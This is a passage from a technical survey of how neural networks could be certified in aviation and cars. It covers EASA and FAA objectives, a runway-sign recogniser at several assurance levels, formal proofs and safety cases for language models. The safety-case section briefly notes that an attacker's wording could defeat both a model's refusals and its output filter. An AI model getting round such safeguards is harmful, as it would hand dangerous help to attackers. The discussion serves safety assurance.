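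Bezzecchi and colleagues list the agency's objectives in more detail. One calls for a quantified generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the network may do on new inputs than in the tests. The simplest such bound says that, with 95 percent confidence, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most

√(ln 20 / 2n)

for n independent test inputs. This is 8.7 percentage points for 200 inputs and 0.87 for 20,000. It holds for any network that the developers fixed before the test, but only if the test inputs are drawn as they will occur in flight. Classical bounds based on the number of parameters don't need a test set, but for deep networks they often exceed 100 percent and so say nothing.

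The agency also wants explanations for engineers and auditors as well as pilots. Where developers can't fully explain a network's internal logic, it expects additional safety measures. According to the comparison in *Runway Sign Classifier*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, none of the agency's objectives corresponds to tracing low-level requirements or to structural coverage. In effect, the agency has accepted that these two kinds of evidence are unavailable.

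### Which texts apply now

Most of these expectations are not yet binding rules. The main European and international texts stand as follows:

| Text | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | AI that assists or cooperates with people | published in March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | adds advanced automation, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | published on 3 June 2026, open for comment until 12 August |
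| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | detailed specifications for trustworthy AI | proposed on 10 November 2025 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | an industry standard for developing learned components | listed as under development in June 2026 |

The dates for EASA's texts come from its announcement of Issue 03 and a summary it prepared for a September conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). NPA 2025-07 is meant to provide a general framework. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would write that framework into the rules for specific areas of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA handles applications through special conditions for each project.

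The industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE are jointly writing a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025, and slides on SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), issued in June 2026, still listed the standard as under development.

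The first version will cover only levels C and D, and only networks trained on labelled examples and then frozen. EASA also won't initially accept learned components at level A or B. Networks whose failure could cause a crash are therefore excluded for now, whatever evidence a developer has.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual applications, applying existing rules where it can and otherwise agreeing with each applicant on how to show compliance. Its 2024 roadmap recommends beginning with low-risk functions and with networks that do not learn during operation.

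Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasizes development processes over the finished network. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the expected error, the confidence in that figure and the sensitivity of the output to small changes in the input. The concern is reasonable, because the highway networks of Cheng and colleagues behaved very differently after training on the same data, yet all of them could have passed a process audit. But EASA also requires tests of the trained and converted network, so the two authorities differ mainly in emphasis.

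Both still have to decide which methods are good enough. EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, that looked for concrete ways to meet the agency's objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) still notes that regulators have given no guidelines on which tools and methods to use. A US report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), also reports uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

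### An airport-sign recogniser at three levels

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, show how much the required evidence depends on what the network is used for. Their hypothetical system finds airport signs in images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. They consider three uses of the same network:

- It reads signs out to the pilot, who can still see them. A failure has a minor effect, so this is level D.
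- It warns the crew about signs such as "do not enter" and brakes if they don't react. The pilot can override it, so this is level C.
- It guides an aircraft that taxis by itself, which is level B or A.

For level D, an object-detection network was trained on images from a flight simulator and tested on simulated images and 50 frames from real videos. Its average precision exceeded 99 percent, above the required 95 percent. Precision here means the number of correct detections divided by the number of real signs, which is usually called recall. A network can score 100 percent on this measure even if it also reports signs where there are none. Separate tests with other objects that carry text partly check for such false detections.

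Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that the network can meet all the level D objectives, as their earlier analysis of DO-178C had suggested. The requirements used arbitrary numbers and did not come from an aircraft project, so the study demonstrates the procedure rather than the safety of a product.

### What two networks and a monitor can replace

Level C adds objectives for the internal design. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev and colleagues add a second network that differs from the first in architecture, programming language, training images and developer. A monitor compares the two networks' outputs and marks the result as invalid if they report different signs or if their boxes in the image overlap too little. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that each network then needs to meet only level D, although the system as a whole is at level C.

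They check 23 additional objectives, with these results:

| Level C objective | Evidence offered |
|---|---|
| Develop low-level requirements | the trained networks count as the low-level requirements |
| Show that these comply with the high-level requirements | tests of the networks |
| Show that the finished code complies with them | tests of the networks, not of the code on the aircraft's computer |
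| Identify low-level requirements with no higher-level source | the two networks and the monitor |
| Trace low-level to high-level requirements | the two networks and the monitor |
| Cover the low-level requirements with tests | the two networks and the monitor |
| Run every statement of the code | the two networks and the monitor |
| Analyse how parts of the code exchange data and control each other | left to conventional methods |

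They count 14 objectives as met, four as covered by tests of the networks alone, and five as justified by the architecture. Their detailed analysis uses the architecture to justify only four of those five, the same four as in the table, and leaves the fifth to conventional methods outside the study.

The architecture is a reason to accept the system even though the traces are still missing. As with redundant versions of ordinary software, the strength of that reason depends on how often both networks fail together. Dmitriev and colleagues measured how closely the boxes overlap but don't report how often both networks err on the same image. Using different simulators makes shared errors less likely, but if neither simulator includes dirty signs, both networks may miss them.

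Disagreements between the two networks also affect safety. If each network misses one sign in 100 and they rarely miss the same one, exactly one of them misses a sign about 2 percent of the time, and the monitor then marks the output as invalid. If the braking system ignores invalid outputs, it fails to react to more signs than it would with one network. The safety benefit therefore depends on the aircraft responding usefully to an invalid output, such as by telling the crew to look for themselves.

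Dmitriev and colleagues chose the monitor's threshold to keep the system available more than 95 percent of the time. They divide the area both boxes share by the total area they cover, and accept any ratio above 0.32. A box can therefore be shifted sideways by half its width from another of the same size and still count as agreeing. They report a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54 for these ratios, which can't both be right, because numbers between 0 and 1 with that mean can't have a standard deviation above 0.47.

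Tracing requirements to data worked better. The researchers listed the conditions the images had to cover and tagged each image with those it met. The list has three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset, which makes 1,296 combinations. A set of 500 images, the size used in the first study, could therefore cover every condition on the list and still leave at least 796 combinations without an image.

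Anyone who compares the two studies can also find a gap without understanding the network's parameters. The system must recognise signs up to 75 metres away, and *Runway Sign Classifier* says it kept the earlier requirements, but its list covers only distances from 10 to 16 metres.

It is also uncertain whether an authority would accept the lower level for each network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a lower level just because a learned component is part of a larger system. An applicant who uses two different networks with a monitor has a stronger argument, but would still have to defend it. For higher levels, Dmitriev and colleagues mention neuron coverage and monitors of neuron activation as possible additions that need further study.

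### Proofs for a maintenance estimator

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, already lets developers of ordinary aviation software use formal proofs instead of some tests if they can justify that the method is sound. EASA and Collins Aerospace examined what proofs could add for neural networks in *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023).

The report's example is a convolutional network, a type often used for images, that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical part, such as a bearing, from a series of measurements of the part's condition. Mechanics could use the estimate to decide when to replace the part. The report defines two main kinds of property and uses verification programs to check them for inputs close to selected series of measurements.

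The first is stability. For a recorded series x0, a small change in the measurements must cause only a small change in the estimate:

if x is within ε of x0, then |f(x) − f(x0)| ≤ δ

The second is monotonicity, which means the estimate must not rise if the measurements show more wear. Because x0 is fixed, f(x0) is a constant, so a verifier can treat this requirement as an ordinary upper limit on the output for all series x that show more wear than x0.

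Proofs of this kind support the European objectives on the stability and robustness of the trained network and on verifying it against its requirements. They would also provide the evidence on sensitivity that the FAA asks for. They cover only the neighbourhoods that someone chose to check, and they don't support the objectives on data quality or show that the estimates are accurate. A network that always returned 500 hours would be stable and would never raise its estimate as wear increased, but it would be useless to a mechanic, so a developer also needs accuracy tests.

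### The first approvals

The best-documented step towards an approval involves Collins Aerospace's network for recommending cruise altitudes. It is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, the training data and the test results to the FAA, and the two agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the rules. The FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, a document for questions that existing guidance doesn't settle.

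Bezzecchi and colleagues say the project shows that learned components can be certified under existing processes. An agreed method doesn't show this, because an applicant still has to carry it out and get the product approved. They expected the first formal European approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's summary for September 2026 lists its guidance, proposals and research but no approved learned component. One may have been approved elsewhere, but there is no documented approval whose evidence other developers could follow.

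### Cars and the EU AI Act

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, also sets levels, from A to D, but here D is the strictest. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver can control it. For hardware, the strictest level has a target of fewer than one dangerous random failure in 100 million hours. For software, the standard recommends reviews and structural coverage instead of a failure rate, so the same difficulty arises with networks as under DO-178C.

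ISO 26262 covers faults, but a network can miss a pedestrian even when nothing is broken. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers this kind of insufficient performance. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI in vehicles. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the AI component, set requirements for its data, test it, monitor it in operation and combine the results in a reasoned argument. This approach is close to learning assurance, but it gives developers more freedom to choose their evidence and leaves more to the assessor's judgment.

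The EU AI Act, which covers many industries, requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and data quality, keep records, allow human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. It does not specify an acceptable failure rate. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026), an amendment has delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

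Neither date applies directly to aircraft or cars. For these, the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes the rules for each sector. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to this obligation.

The Act states its duties in general terms and leaves the detail to technical standards. A provider that follows a standard officially recognised under the Act is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their 2025 deadline for delivering these standards, which was one reason for moving the dates. Without the standards, providers have to work out for themselves what level of robustness is appropriate.

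### Rules for frozen networks and the paths inside them

Neither the AI Act nor EASA's summary of its framework mentions networks that route inputs to different parameters. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements in NPA 2025-07 as independent of the technology. The scope of ED-324 depends on how developers train a network and whether it keeps learning. A mixture of experts with fixed parameters counts as frozen even though its active parameters change with every input, so routing alone wouldn't exclude it from ED-324.

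An authority can still ask about routing under the general objectives, for example when it checks running time. The sign recogniser has to process an image within 100 milliseconds. If a version with early exits took 40 milliseconds for easy images and 120 for hard ones, it would meet the limit on average but exceed it on the hard images, where the pilot most needs help. The developer therefore has to show the running time of the longest path.

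Test data raise a similar problem when an expert is rarely used. If 20,000 test images give good results overall, but one expert runs on only one image in 1,000, the tests use that expert only about 20 times. By the rule of three, even 20 correct results do not rule out a failure rate of about 15 percent on such images. The objective on representative data gives an authority grounds to ask for more of these images. The authority can also ask for evidence that the aircraft's computer selects the same experts as the test computer, since a rounding difference can change the selection when experts' scores are close.

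### Safety cases for language models

A general-purpose language model has no single function from which an authority could derive an assurance level. Users choose the tasks, harm often depends on what they do with an answer, and the model is too large for a verifier to check. Some developers and researchers have therefore turned to the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear and rail industries have used safety cases for decades. OpenAI's proposal of September 2026 would apply them to frontier models, the most capable ones.

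The developer starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that advanced AI is safe: the model is unable to cause a disaster, outside controls prevent it from doing so, it is trustworthy although it could cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it safe.

Suppose a developer claims that a chatbot will not give a user working instructions for a chemical weapon. If tests show that the model lacks the knowledge, the developer can cite that as evidence. Once a newer model has the knowledge, the developer needs another argument, perhaps that the model refuses 99 percent of such requests and that a separate filter stops 99 percent of the remaining answers. Together they would let through one request in 10,000 if the filter works equally well on the answers that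 get past the refusals. That rate would not apply to an attacker who finds a wording that defeats both, because that attacker will succeed every time.

Unlike a list of test results, the safety case makes this assumption visible, so a reviewer can challenge it. The weakness of a safety case is that the developer usually chooses the claims, the evidence and the acceptable level of risk. In aviation, the authorities set the acceptable risk in advance and can refuse approval. If no outsider can reject a safety case, it is closer to a company's explanation of its own decision than to certification.

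### Matching the evidence to the objectives

An authority can use most of the methods for some objective, including several that can't show a requirement holds for every allowed input. The objectives below come mainly from EASA's framework. An applicant would normally need to combine several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Objective it can support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Traces from requirements to data and training runs | suitable data; a record of how the developers made the network | the network may not have learned what the data were meant to teach |
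| Structural coverage of the code | correct implementation of the arithmetic | a faulty weight passes unnoticed |
| Neuron coverage | variety of the tests | no reliable link to faults |
| Explanations of components or experts | explainability for engineers and auditors | they may be wrong on inputs that nobody sampled |
| Proofs about outputs | stability, robustness and requirements written as formulas | limited network size; many requirements have no formula; rounding needs separate analysis |
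| Certificates from randomized smoothing | stability around a single input | they cover the majority vote, not a single run |
| Random tests without failures | performance and generalisation | very low failure rates need too many tests; the mix of inputs may change |
| Two different networks and a comparison | a reason to accept missing traces and coverage at level C | shared errors |
| Monitors and fallbacks | monitoring in operation; limiting the harm from remaining faults | wrong outputs can have familiar patterns; some functions have no safe fallback |
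| Safety case | the overall argument that the risk is acceptable | the developer may choose its own standard of proof |
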